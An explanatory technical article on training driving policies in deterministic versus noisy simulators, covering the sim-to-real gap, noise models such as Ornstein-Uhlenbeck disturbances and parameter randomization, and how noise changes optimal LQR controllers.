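# Training driving and control policies in deterministic and noisy simulators: effects on robustness when the real vehicle differs

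## Simulators, policies and the gap between training and deployment

Engineers who build self-driving cars, racing cars and small robot vehicles often train the driving software in a simulator, a program that calculates how a vehicle moves in response to steering, throttle and brakes. A simulated car can crash thousands of times, and the only cost is the computing. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the vehicle observes into a steering and acceleration command. Engineers then install the policy on a real vehicle, whose physics never quite match the simulator's, and the policy often drives worse than it did in training. This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

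One response is to make the simulator noisy on purpose. In a deterministic simulator, the same vehicle state and command always produce the same next state. A noisy simulator adds random disturbances, so the car may end up slightly to one side of where the command would have put it, or slightly slower. Robotics researchers were already comparing noise levels in 1995. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the early purpose of adding noise as keeping the learner from fitting small details of the simulator.

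Suppose a team uses the same learning algorithm to train two policies, one in a simulator with exact physics and one in a noisy copy, and then runs both on the same real car. Which policy drives better depends on how the real car differs from the simulated one. The policy trained without noise may leave too little margin for error, because the simulated car always carried out its actions exactly. The other policy learned to control a car whose movements vary at random, so it may be needlessly slow and cautious if the real car's movements don't.

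### States, commands and returns

The state is the list of numbers that describes the vehicle at one instant, such as its position, heading, speed and steering angle. The command (an "action" in most of the literature) is what the policy sends to the vehicle at that instant. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the command. With deterministic dynamics, this rule is a function, s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)). With noisy dynamics, it is a probability distribution, P(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)), from which the simulator draws the next state.

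Designers also write a reward, a number for each step that might be positive for progress along the road and heavily negative for a collision. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a lap or a trip through a junction. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the notation of Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, the expected return of a policy π in an environment M is

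J_M(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · R(s(t), a(t)) ],

where E is the average over everything random in the environment and in the policy. Other authors write V for the same kind of quantity and speak of the policy's "value".

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return by trying commands and favouring those that lead to higher returns. Imitation learning copies an expert driver's commands, but *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy degrades in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Reinforcement learning can go beyond the demonstrations, but it optimizes the simulated return. If the simulated tyres grip better than the real ones, taking corners too fast for the real vehicle raises that return, and a good optimizer will find a policy that does so.

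### The kinematic bicycle model

The standard example of deterministic vehicle dynamics is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. In the version of Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, the state consists of the position (X, Y), the heading ψ, the speed V and the front steering angle δ. The commands are an acceleration u₁ and a steering rate u₂. The state then changes as follows:

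- rate of change of X = V cos(ψ + β)
- rate of change of Y = V sin(ψ + β)
- rate of change of ψ = (V / l_r) sin β
- rate of change of V = u₁
- rate of change of δ = u₂

Here l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles, and β is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre of gravity travels. Geometry alone determines β from the steering angle δ: tan β = tan δ · l_r / (l_f + l_r). In the simplest scheme, a simulator multiplies each rate by a short time step, such as a tenth of a second, adds the result to the state, and repeats. The same commands from the same starting state should produce the same path every time.

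The model takes little computation because it contains so little. It has no mass or moment of inertia, as *Nonholonomic dynamics and control of road vehicles* (2021) notes, so a van full of gravel drives identically to an empty one with the same axle distances. Its wheels roll exactly where they point. Polack and colleagues compared the model with a much fuller one on curves of constant radius and concluded that it holds as long as lateral acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is gravity. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, that limit is about 56 km/h if μ is 1, and about 40 km/h if rain has halved the friction. Ordinary driving mostly stays within such limits, but an emergency swerve exceeds them. Sources disagree somewhat on the exact thresholds. For the next model up, a bicycle with mass and linear tyre forces, *Model Validity in Observers*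 (2025) cites one source that allows 0.4g and another that stops at 0.2g.

People do train driving policies on models this simple. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) is an example. Its method produces a trajectory that a conventional steering controller makes the real car follow, rather than sending the learned policy's raw commands to the car. The paper's stated reason is that simplified training dynamics commonly degrade transfer.

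### What the simple model leaves out

A real tyre slips sideways before it grips, and weight shifts between the wheels in a corner. The steering motor does nothing for a moment after a command (delay), then takes time to reach the requested angle (lag). Passengers and cargo change the vehicle's mass, wind pushes the body, and the road may be wet or dirty.

*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis et al., 2026) measures the effects of several of these omissions. It compares a recorded lap by an autonomous race car at Monza, with speeds up to 267 km/h, with simulations of the same lap using the same controller and eight versions of the vehicle model, each run 30 times. The main measure was the car's largest sideways deviation from its planned path. With the most detailed model, the simulated value differed from the real one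 by about 0.1 metres on average. Leaving out load transfer between the wheels raised the error to about 0.2 metres. Using a cruder tyre model, or reducing the vehicle to a single track like a bicycle's, raised it to 0.3 to 0.4 metres, more than 40% of the real value. Assuming perfect, instant actuators gave about the same error as the full model on this measure, but the distortion it caused did not shrink at lower speeds, as it did for most of the other simplifications.

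Near the limit of grip, lowering the tyre grip and stiffness by 10% changed the simulated car's behaviour over 18 times as much as any of the structural simplifications did. A detailed model with the wrong friction can therefore be worse than a simple model with the right friction. Sagmeister and colleagues used a fixed controller designed to tolerate model errors, and they expect larger differences with a less robust controller. A learned policy could well be less robust, since its training may not have penalized reliance on the simulator's particular tyres.

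Some of these errors are fixed and others vary, which matters when training with noise. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, sent identical steering commands to a small physical car and to its digital twin. The twin's turning radius was about 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 to the left. This is a fixed bias, unlike a random disturbance that averages out to zero. The effect of a gust of wind or a patch of gravel is closer to a random disturbance. Sagmeister and colleagues suspect something of the kind at one point of the Monza lap, where nearly all their models predicted too small a deviation, but they lacked the data to check. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators tend either to ignore such varying effects or to reduce them to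 simple Gaussian noise. It is much less obvious whether noise in training also protects a policy against fixed errors.

### Gaps in sensing and in other people's behaviour

The problems discussed so far belong to the dynamics gap, in which the vehicle responds to a command differently from its simulated counterpart. Huang and colleagues moved a policy from the open-source driving simulator CARLA onto a full-size Ford E-Transit van without further training on the road (zero-shot transfer). They attribute the dynamics gap to differences in wheelbase, steering ratio, actuator latency, longitudinal dynamics and the contact between tyre and road. Their policy also faced an observation gap, because in CARLA it had received a clean, complete overhead map of its surroundings, while the van had to reconstruct such a map from one forward-facing camera.

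*Physical AI* (2026) recommends isolating the dynamics gap by replaying the same command sequence in simulation and on the hardware and comparing the responses. The sensing gap can easily be larger. On a difficult obstacle course, one of the driving systems that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested failed in four of eight real runs and in none of eight simulated ones. When they bypassed perception by giving it the true obstacle positions, it succeeded in all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. A second system, which steers directly from camera images, showed the opposite pattern on the same course, failing in all five simulated runs but in none of the real ones.

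Simulators usually represent other road users as simplified agents with preset motions and basic reactions. Aljalbout and colleagues classify human behaviour under dynamics, which is formally correct because a pedestrian's actions help determine the next state. In practice, however, the remedies for unrealistic road users and unrealistic vehicles have little in common, since a better tyre model won't make a simulated pedestrian hesitate like a real one. The discussion below deals mainly with the dynamics gap in the narrower sense of the vehicle's own response.

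### Two measures of the sim-to-real gap

There are two common ways to put a number on the gap, and they answer different questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, take one policy and subtract its real performance from its simulated performance. This is the drop:

drop = J_sim(π) − J_real(π).

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, leave the simulated score out altogether and ask how far the policy falls short of the best policy anyone could run on the real system. This is the shortfall:

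shortfall = V*(real) − V^π(real).

The two can conflict. Suppose the best possible return on the real car is 90 and both policies are scored in the same clean simulator.

| | Simulated return | Real return | Drop | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, from exact physics | 95 | 75 | 20 | 15 |
| Policy B, from heavy noise | 62 | 60 | 2 | 30 |

Policy B transfers almost perfectly as measured by the drop, but it is the worse driver as measured by the shortfall. Aljalbout and colleagues use the absolute value of the drop and say that sim-to-real transfer should minimize it. Taken literally, that objective is too weak, because a policy that leaves the car parked earns the same return in simulation and in reality and therefore has no drop.

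Conversely, the shortfall can be zero when the drop is positive. Suppose a simulator understates air resistance and the task is to reach a set speed as soon as possible. Full throttle is the best command both in the simulator and on the road, so the shortfall is zero, but the simulated car reaches the speed sooner, so the drop is positive. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) builds on the general observation that, under certain conditions, an imperfect simulator still yields the policy that is optimal in reality.

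The shortfall cannot be calculated for an actual car because nobody knows V*(real). Two policies can still be compared on the same vehicle, because V* is the same for both and cancels, so the difference between their shortfalls is the difference between their real returns. The drop remains useful as a measure of how far to trust a simulated score, provided that both policies are tested in the same simulator. If policy B's simulated return came from its own noisy training environment, the two drops would not be comparable.

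There is also a statistical reason to expect simulated scores to be too high. Muratore and colleagues consider a designer who draws n sets of physical constants, such as masses and friction coefficients, and searches for the policy with the best average return across those n simulators. On average, the winning score is at least as high as the best that any single policy could achieve over the whole range of constants, because the search favours policies that happen to suit the n draws. They call the excess the simulation optimization bias and show that, in expectation, more draws never increase it. The proof assumes that the real system's constants come from the same distribution as the draws, so it does not cover effects that the simulator omits. Such effects can change how the policies rank as well as lower their scores. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous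 Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026) describes a recurring "performance flip" in racing, in which the policy that ranks first in simulation loses to its rivals on the track.

### Degrees of determinism

In these comparisons, "deterministic" usually describes only the vehicle physics, not the whole simulation. Starting positions may vary between episodes, and other drivers may behave randomly. The learner usually adds randomness too, because it has to try different commands to find out which are better. In the formal set-up of Muratore and colleagues, both the starting state and the policy's commands are drawn from probability distributions. A policy trained in a deterministic simulator has therefore normally experienced some variation, including the effects of its own occasional bad steering inputs.

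A simulator can also be deterministic within each episode but change its physics between episodes. *TerraTransfer* (2026) trains driving policies on a version of the bicycle model that samples new coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5 for each vehicle's throttle, steering, acceleration and velocity at the start of every episode. Until the next reset, the same state and command give that vehicle the same response.

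Some simulators also vary unintentionally. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, define a deterministic simulation as one that always produces the same result from the same history of states and actions. They found that CARLA, which runs on a game engine, does not meet this definition. In repeated runs of identical scenarios, positions strayed from their average by up to 59 centimetres. They propose accepting variation within a set tolerance, and chose 1 centimetre for urban tests. CARLA stayed within it only when the computer ran at no more than 75% of its capacity and the simulation stopped at the first collision. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) also reports divergence after a collision. Five runs of one CARLA scenario with the same random seed matched exactly until a crash, then split into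 two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The race-car simulation of Sagmeister and colleagues was not repeatable either, even with sensor noise switched off, because its software modules run asynchronously and the controller's numerical solver is non-deterministic.

Accidental variation of this kind makes measurement harder, since a single run is only one sample of what the policy does. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes this variation from the sim-to-real gap. Chance and colleagues make the same distinction, calling a simulator precise if it repeats its results and accurate if its results match real driving. The kinematic bicycle model is precise but inaccurate for the van full of gravel, because it makes the same error on every run.

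## Forms of noise in a simulated vehicle

A driving simulator repeats the same steps, often between ten and a hundred times per simulated second. It gives the policy an observation of the current state, receives a command, computes the vehicle's response, and stores the result as the next state. A designer can insert random numbers at any step.

| Where the noise enters | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
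| Observation | o(t) = s(t) + n(t) | An error in the measured distance to the kerb |
| Delay | applied command = a(t − d) | Steering that responds 40 milliseconds late |
| Command | a′(t) = a(t) + ε(t), or g · a(t) | An uneven throttle, or one that is always weak |
| Forces on the body | m · dv/dt = F(s, a) + f_r(t) | A gust of wind |
| Next state | s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)) + w(t) | A sudden jump to one side |
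| Physical parameters | θ′ = θ · X | A heavier load |

Here n, ε, f_r and w are random values, d is a delay, g is a gain and X a random factor, both close to 1, and θ is a physical constant such as the vehicle's mass. Per-step noise is a random value that the simulator draws or updates at every step. The simulator can instead draw a value at the start of an episode and hold it until the end.

### Observations and delays

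Observation noise affects the vehicle's path only through the policy's reactions, because it doesn't change the simulated physics. The simplest version adds a Gaussian error to each measurement. *CycleRL* (2026), which trains a controller for a riderless bicycle, uses errors with a standard deviation between 1% and 20% of the signal's magnitude.

Errors in perceiving other road users have more structure. Capasso, Bacchiani and Broggi (2020), in *From Simulation to Real World Maneuver Execution using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to enter roundabouts. They perturb the observed position, size and heading of other cars, and at some time steps they omit a car. In the traffic simulator SUMO, a simulated driver's error in judging the gap to the car ahead persists and drifts over time, and the drift is stronger when the driver is less attentive (*Driver State*). According to a reply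 on the sumo-user mailing list, *Perception errors*, by default a driver who overestimates the gap also overestimates the speed of the car ahead, and the model assumes an average error of zero. That assumption would not suit a distance sensor mounted slightly askew, which errs in the same direction every time.

When a simulator includes a delay, the vehicle carries out each command some time after the policy chose it. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies delays of up to 40 milliseconds to its simulated racing drones. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 0.8 metres in that time. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) draws a delay between 30 and 40 milliseconds for each flight and keeps it constant throughout. *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields*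 (2025) redraws the delay at random intervals during the flight so that the policy cannot adapt to a single value.

Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, train a 1:10-scale car to recover from skids and model the lag in its steering as

dδ/dt = (δ_ref − δ) / T,

where δ is the steering angle, δ_ref is the angle the policy asked for, and T is a time constant. After T seconds the wheels have completed about 63% of the turn. The team estimated T from recordings of the real car and then varied it at random during training, because the car has no steering feedback and its actuators are therefore the least certain part of the model.

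### Commands and forces

Applied to the kinematic bicycle model, independent Gaussian noise adds a fresh random number to the acceleration u₁ and the steering rate u₂ at every step:

u₁′(t) = u₁(t) + ε₁(t), with ε₁ drawn from N(0, σ₁²),

u₂′(t) = u₂(t) + ε₂(t), with ε₂ drawn from N(0, σ₂²).

N(0, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The draws are independent, so a forward push at one step doesn't make a forward push at the next step more likely. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this noise at three levels, from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s² for acceleration and from 0.1 to 0.3 radians per second for the steering rate. It uses the noise to test finished driving planners, but a training simulator can use the same formulas.

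Their other form of noise is correlated, which means that its value persists over several steps. It follows an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull back towards zero. If x is the current disturbance and Δt the length of a step, then

x(t + Δt) = x(t) − λ · x(t) · Δt + σ · √Δt · ε(t), with ε drawn from N(0, 1).

The simulator adds a disturbance x to the command and updates it at each step using x(t + Δt) = x(t) − λ · x(t) · Δt + σ · √Δt · ε(t). The middle term removes a fraction of the existing disturbance, and the last term adds a new random shock. The reversion rate λ sets how quickly old shocks fade. Canevaro and colleagues use λ = 2 per second, which gives a correlation time of 1/λ = 0.5 seconds. With a step of 0.1 seconds and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes x(t + Δt) = 0.8 · x(t) + 0.158 · ε(t), so each step removes a fifth of the existing disturbance.

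The symbol σ has a different meaning in the two formulas. For independent noise, it is the size of the disturbance. In the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, it controls the size of the shocks, and the typical size of the disturbance at any instant is σ/√(2λ), or 0.25 m/s² in this example. Canevaro and colleagues use the same three values of σ for both forms so that readers can compare them directly. The correlated disturbance is therefore half as large at any instant, yet all five of their planners scored lower under it at the highest σ.

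Noise can also enter as a force. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, study random force injection, which adds a random force f_r to the simulator's equations of motion at every step:

M(q) · dv/dt + c(q, v) = τ + F_ext + f_r.

M(q) describes how the machine's mass is distributed in position q, v is its velocity, c collects effects such as gravity and friction, τ is the effort of the motors, and F_ext is the force from contact with other objects. Each component of the random force f_r is drawn from a uniform distribution centred on zero. For a car on a straight road, the equation reduces to the one in the table, and it takes a random force of 750 newtons to change the acceleration of a 1,500 kg car by 0.5 m/s². The kinematic bicycle model has no mass, so users have to add noise to the commands instead.

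Noise in forces can also persist from one time step to the next. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a 1:10-scale car to drift, which means cornering with the tyres sliding. It disturbs the simulated tyre forces by d, which changes every 0.01 seconds according to d(t+1) = 0.95 · d(t) + 0.1 · ε(t). This is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck formula with different constants, and its correlation time is about 0.2 seconds.

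### Physical parameters

Parameter randomization redraws the vehicle's constants for each episode, as *TerraTransfer* does. The documentation of the simulator that Ilie and colleagues built, Gym-Khana's *Sim2Real Transfer*, gives the rule as

θ′ = θ · X, with X drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ.

Its sample settings use σ = 0.05 for mass and 0.02 for yaw inertia, the car's resistance to being turned. The simulator cuts off draws more than three standard deviations from 1, so a car with a nominal mass of 1,500 kg weighs between 1,275 and 1,725 kg in training.

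Each draw has to start from the original value of θ. If the simulator instead rescaled the previous episode's mass, the changes would accumulate, and a 5% spread would grow to roughly 50% after 100 episodes. Ilie and colleagues avoid this and randomize only the quantities they consider uncertain or influential: the steering lag, the limits on steering rate and acceleration, and four tyre parameters. They turn the randomization off when evaluating in simulation.

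### Drift over five seconds

Suppose a simulated car should hold a constant speed for 5 seconds and nothing corrects its errors. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the simulator takes 50 steps.

Independent acceleration noise with σ = 0.5 m/s² changes the speed by about 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m/s in each 0.1 s step. Positive and negative changes partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 50 steps, the speed error is about 0.05 × √50 ≈ 0.35 m/s.

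For the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with σ = 0.5 and λ = 2, each new shock has a typical size of 0.158 m/s² and then fades by a fifth per step. Its total effect on speed is

0.158 × 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.158 × 0.1 × 5 ≈ 0.079 m/s.

Fifty such shocks give 0.079 × √50 ≈ 0.56 m/s. The last few have not yet taken full effect, which lowers the figure to about 0.52 m/s.

A constant offset of 0.5 m/s² needs no statistics, because nothing cancels: 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 m/s.

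| Disturbance | Typical size at any instant | Speed error after 5 s | Speed error after 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.5 m/s² | 0.35 m/s | 0.71 m/s |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise | 0.25 m/s² | 0.52 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| Constant offset | 0.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s | 10 m/s |

The error depends on the persistence of the noise as well as its size. Independent noise of 0.25 m/s² would produce an error of only 0.18 m/s after 5 seconds, about a third of the error from correlated noise of the same instantaneous size. Over longer periods, the offset's effect exceeds the others by more, because it grows in proportion to time, while the effects of independent and correlated noise roughly double when the duration quadruples.

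Noise in the steering rate affects the car's path by changing the angle of its wheels. Independent noise of 0.1 radians per second leaves the wheels about 4 degrees off after 5 seconds, and the car keeps turning for as long as they stay that way. A policy that observes the car's speed and position will correct much of this. Its corrections go in both directions under independent noise, but all in the same direction under a constant offset.

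### Matching noise to real defects

Canevaro and colleagues describe independent noise as an imitation of mechanical jitter, which is reasonable. They use the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process to represent crosswinds and misaligned wheels. It suits a gusty crosswind, although a gust lasting several seconds would need a lower reversion rate than theirs. It matches misalignment less well, because a misaligned wheel pulls to the same side for the whole journey, while their process has a mean of zero and loses most of its correlation within a second. An offset fixed for the episode would be closer. However, Canevaro and colleagues say they intend their noise as a standard stress test, not as a faithful copy of particular faults.

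Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, compared the two timings directly on a simulated four-legged robot. One policy trained with a random torque that changed at every control step:

joint torque = controller output + τ_r, with τ_r redrawn at each step.

Another trained with an offset:

joint torque = controller output + τ_o, with τ_o redrawn only at the start of each episode.

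The robot's body weighed 27 kg throughout training. The researchers then had it climb stairs with body masses between 22 and 65 kg. Two policies had on average a 53% better success rate across these masses than the policy trained with per-step torques alone. One was trained with offsets, and the other with offsets in half of the parallel simulations and per-step torques in the rest. This result fits the drift calculation, because an extra load makes a leg sag in a constant direction, as an offset does.

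Even an offset isn't quite the same as a wrong mass. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) shows that wrong physical parameters have the same effect as an extra force that depends on the machine's state. Suppose a simulated car weighs 1,500 kg, the real one weighs 300 kg more, and the brakes apply 6,000 newtons to both. The simulated car slows at 4 m/s² and the real one at 3.3 m/s². To reproduce the real motion, the simulator would have to push the lighter car forwards with 1,000 newtons during this braking, backwards under acceleration, and not at all at constant speed.

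Independent zero-mean noise cannot reproduce the error caused by an unmodelled load, because the noise's direction is unrelated to what the car is doing. From 20 m/s, the simulated car stops in 50 metres and the loaded car in 60. Noisy brakes would make some stops longer and others shorter, but the loaded car overshoots every time. Most modelling errors are systematic in this way. Randomizing the mass reproduces the error exactly if the range includes the loaded car's 1,800 kg. The 15% limit in Gym-Khana's sample settings would put the top of the range just below that mass.

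Latency also has a fixed direction, since a delayed actuator is never early. This weakens Campanaro and colleagues' argument that per-step torques imitate latency because a disturbed joint reaches its target sometimes earlier and sometimes later. If a car's steering lags on the way into a bend, the car runs wide, and averaging over many bends does not remove the error. The direct remedy is to simulate the delay. Maghsoumi and Fallah argue that, in racing, randomization addresses uncertainty about the model and the sensors but does not eliminate timing problems in the software that runs the policy. They recommend including the delay in the controller's predictions or in the state it works from.

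Parameter randomization also has limits, since it can only vary constants that the simulator already contains. Cha and colleagues give examples from robot joints, such as friction that changes as the parts begin to move. Another example is the small car that Lambertenghi and colleagues drove, which turned less sharply than its digital twin, especially to the left. Its path curved as if the steering had lost about 30% of its effect and also pulled constantly to the right. A random steering gain could cover the lost 30% if its range were wide enough, but it could not produce the pull, because a gain scales left and right turns equally. To reproduce the pull, the simulator needs a random steering offset.

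Cha and colleagues generate the extra force with a small neural network so that it isn't limited by the simulator's own equations. The network takes the robot's state as input and outputs a torque, and they draw its weights at random for each episode. The disturbance then depends on what the robot is doing, as a real modelling error does, but the designer doesn't have to choose a formula for it.

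Many projects combine several forms. Zhou and colleagues redraw the tyre parameters for each episode to represent lasting differences in grip, and use the correlated force for brief ones. In difficult simulated tests, the policy trained without the correlated force succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 75% for the fully randomized policy. Yet they report that only the fully randomized policy transferred to the real car, though they give no real-world scores for the others. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy from the company comma.ai that runs in a driver-assistance system on real roads. The vehicle model in its training simulator includes delayed steering and wind.

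### Faults in practice

Clipping can bias zero-mean noise. A simulator normally limits commands to what the vehicle can do, so when the policy commands full throttle, the limit cancels every random increase but lets every decrease through. With independent noise of 0.5 m/s², the average loss of acceleration is about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 m/s², which reduces speed by 1 m/s over 5 seconds. This is nearly three times the random drift in the earlier example. In effect, the policy has trained on a car with a weaker engine. Racing policies spend much of their time at such limits, so the effect on them could be considerable.

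The length of the simulation step also affects how strongly noise disturbs the car. With independent noise of 0.5 m/s², shortening the step from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds reduces the speed error after 5 seconds from 0.35 to 0.11 m/s, because the car receives more pushes but each acts for a shorter time. Two teams that both report "Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5" may therefore have trained on disturbances of different strength if their step lengths differed. The factor √Δt in the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck formula compensates for this effect.

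Noise added directly to the state can produce motion that no vehicle could perform. If a simulator shifts a car 20 centimetres to the left without changing its heading or speed, the car has slid sideways without any force acting on it, and may have ended up inside a barrier. *Modelling Generalized Forces with Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Jeong, Kay and colleagues, 2019) corrects a simulated robot arm with forces for this reason, because states produced by the equations of motion are physically consistent. Direct changes to the state can still be useful for simulating rare, sudden events. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) imitates a shove by resetting the velocity of a four-legged robot to a random value between −1 and 1 m/s every 10 to 15 seconds. Applied to a car travelling at 20 m/s, the same rule would instantly cut its speed to 1 m/s or less, so a designer would have to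 add the random value to the current velocity instead.

When Campanaro and colleagues applied random forces of more than 5 newtons to their robot's body, it learned to bounce on all four legs at once. This gait resisted disturbances but wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot, so they confined the noise to the joints, which the robot controls directly.

Randomizing parameters can also produce an impossible vehicle. The distances from the centre of gravity to the two axles must add up to the wheelbase, so Gym-Khana randomizes the front distance and recalculates the rear one. It also makes the left steering limit mirror the right one. Other conflicts are harder to foresee. Valassakis and colleagues had to set between 31 and 67 parameters, depending on the task, and found that some combinations made the simulator behave so destructively that learning suffered. Random force injection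 required only 7 to 13 settings and transferred at least as well to their robot arm.

Finally, a low-level controller may remove the noise before it much affects the vehicle. Many policies choose a target speed and leave the throttle to a simpler controller. Suppose that this controller corrects speed errors with a time constant T, as in the lag equation of Ilie and colleagues, and that a constant disturbance of 0.5 m/s² acts on the car. The speed error then settles at 0.5 × T, where the correction balances the disturbance. If T is 0.2 seconds, the error is 0.1 m/s. Without the controller, it would reach 2.5 m/s after 5 seconds. This is realistic if the real car has an equally good controller, but if the real controller is slower, the policy will meet larger errors on the road than it did in training. Noise added to the target speed is not cancelled in this way, because the controller follows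 the noisy target. However, the lag smooths out rapid changes, so mostly the persistent part of the noise reaches the wheels.

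## How noise changes the best policy

Noise in a simulator can change which policy is best and how well the learning algorithm searches for it. If we assume for now that training always finds the best policy for the simulator used, any difference between a policy trained with noise and one trained without it comes from the simulators.

The standard setting for studying how noise changes the best policy is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), because its best policy has an exact formula. The dynamics are linear, so the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command. This is roughly true of a car that stays close to a straight line at a steady speed. The cost is quadratic, so doubling an error quadruples its cost. Minimizing this cost is the same as maximizing a return in reinforcement learning, except that the sign is reversed.

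### Additive noise

In the smallest version, one number x is the car's sideways distance from its intended line, and one number u is a sideways correction:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + b · u(t), with a cost of q · x² + r · u² at each step.

The constant a determines how the error changes if the policy does nothing, and b determines how strongly the car responds to a command. The weights q and r set how heavily errors and commands are penalized. In this example, all four equal 1, so an uncorrected error stays the same and a command of −1 moves the car back by 1.

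Doubling the starting error doubles every later error and command, so the lowest possible total cost from x has the form p · x² for some number p. The best command minimizes the cost of this step plus the cost of everything after it:

q · x² + r · u² + p · (a · x + b · u)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −K · x, where

K = a · b · p / (r + b² · p).

K is the feedback gain. With this command, the total has to equal p · x², and so

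p = q + a² · p − a² · b² · p² / (r + b² · p).

When all four constants are 1, this reduces to p² = p + 1. The solution is p = 1.618, which gives K = 0.618. The best policy removes 62% of the error at each step.

Now add a random push w to the next state at every step, with mean zero and variance σ². The expected future cost becomes

E[p · (a · x + b · u + w)²] = p · (a · x + b · u)² + p · σ²,

because the cross term contains the mean of w, which is zero. The extra p · σ² is the same for every command, so the best command does not change and K is still 0.618. This property is known as certainty equivalence: the best policy for the noisy system is the best policy for a system in which every disturbance takes its average value.

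Noise does raise the cost. Because the random pushes never stop, cost is measured as an average per step. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) gives the general formula. For a single state it is p · σ², or about 0.40 if σ is 0.5 and 1.62 if σ is 1. The formula also holds for gains other than the best one, each with its own p, so more noise multiplies the cost of every gain by the same factor and does not change their ranking.

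The term "certainty equivalence" also has a riskier meaning. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses it for designing a controller as if an estimated model were exactly right. In the paper's example, commands are heavily penalized (r = 1000), the true a is 1.05, and the estimate is 1.01. The best gain for the estimate is 0.0424. On the true system, this gain multiplies the error by 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076 at each step, so the error doubles in about 90 steps. Adding independent Gaussian pushes of any strength to the faulty simulator would not help, because the best gain would still be 0.0424.

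This result depends on the pushes being independent. If each push instead keeps 80% of the previous one, like the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise in the earlier drift calculation, a car that is off to the left has probably been pushed left and will probably be pushed left again. If the policy's only input is the current x, its best gain rises to about 1.35, which would double the cost in a clean simulator. A policy with memory can do better by calculating the last push, keeping the gain of 0.618 on the error and adding a separate correction for the predicted next push.

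Observation noise has the opposite effect on a policy without memory. If the error in the measured x has the same variance as the pushes, the best gain falls to about 0.41, because a strong response would mostly be a reaction to measurement errors. Here too, a policy with memory can combine several measurements into a better estimate of x and apply a gain of 0.618 to that estimate.

### Noise that multiplies the dynamics

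Additive noise has the same strength whatever the car is doing. Multiplicative noise grows with the error or the command:

x(t+1) = (a + δ(t)) · x(t) + (b + γ(t)) · u(t).

Here δ and γ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variances α and β, and the simulator redraws them at every step. The expected future cost is now

p · (a · x + b · u)² + α · p · x² + β · p · u².

Both new terms resemble prices that were already in the problem. Noise in a has the same effect as raising the price of errors from q to q + α · p, and noise in b has the same effect as raising the price of commands from r to r + β · p. The formulas become

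K = a · b · p / (r + (b² + β) · p),

p = q + α · p + a² · p − a² · b² · p² / (r + (b² + β) · p).

*Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise* (Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers, 2019) gives the matrix version for systems with many states and commands.

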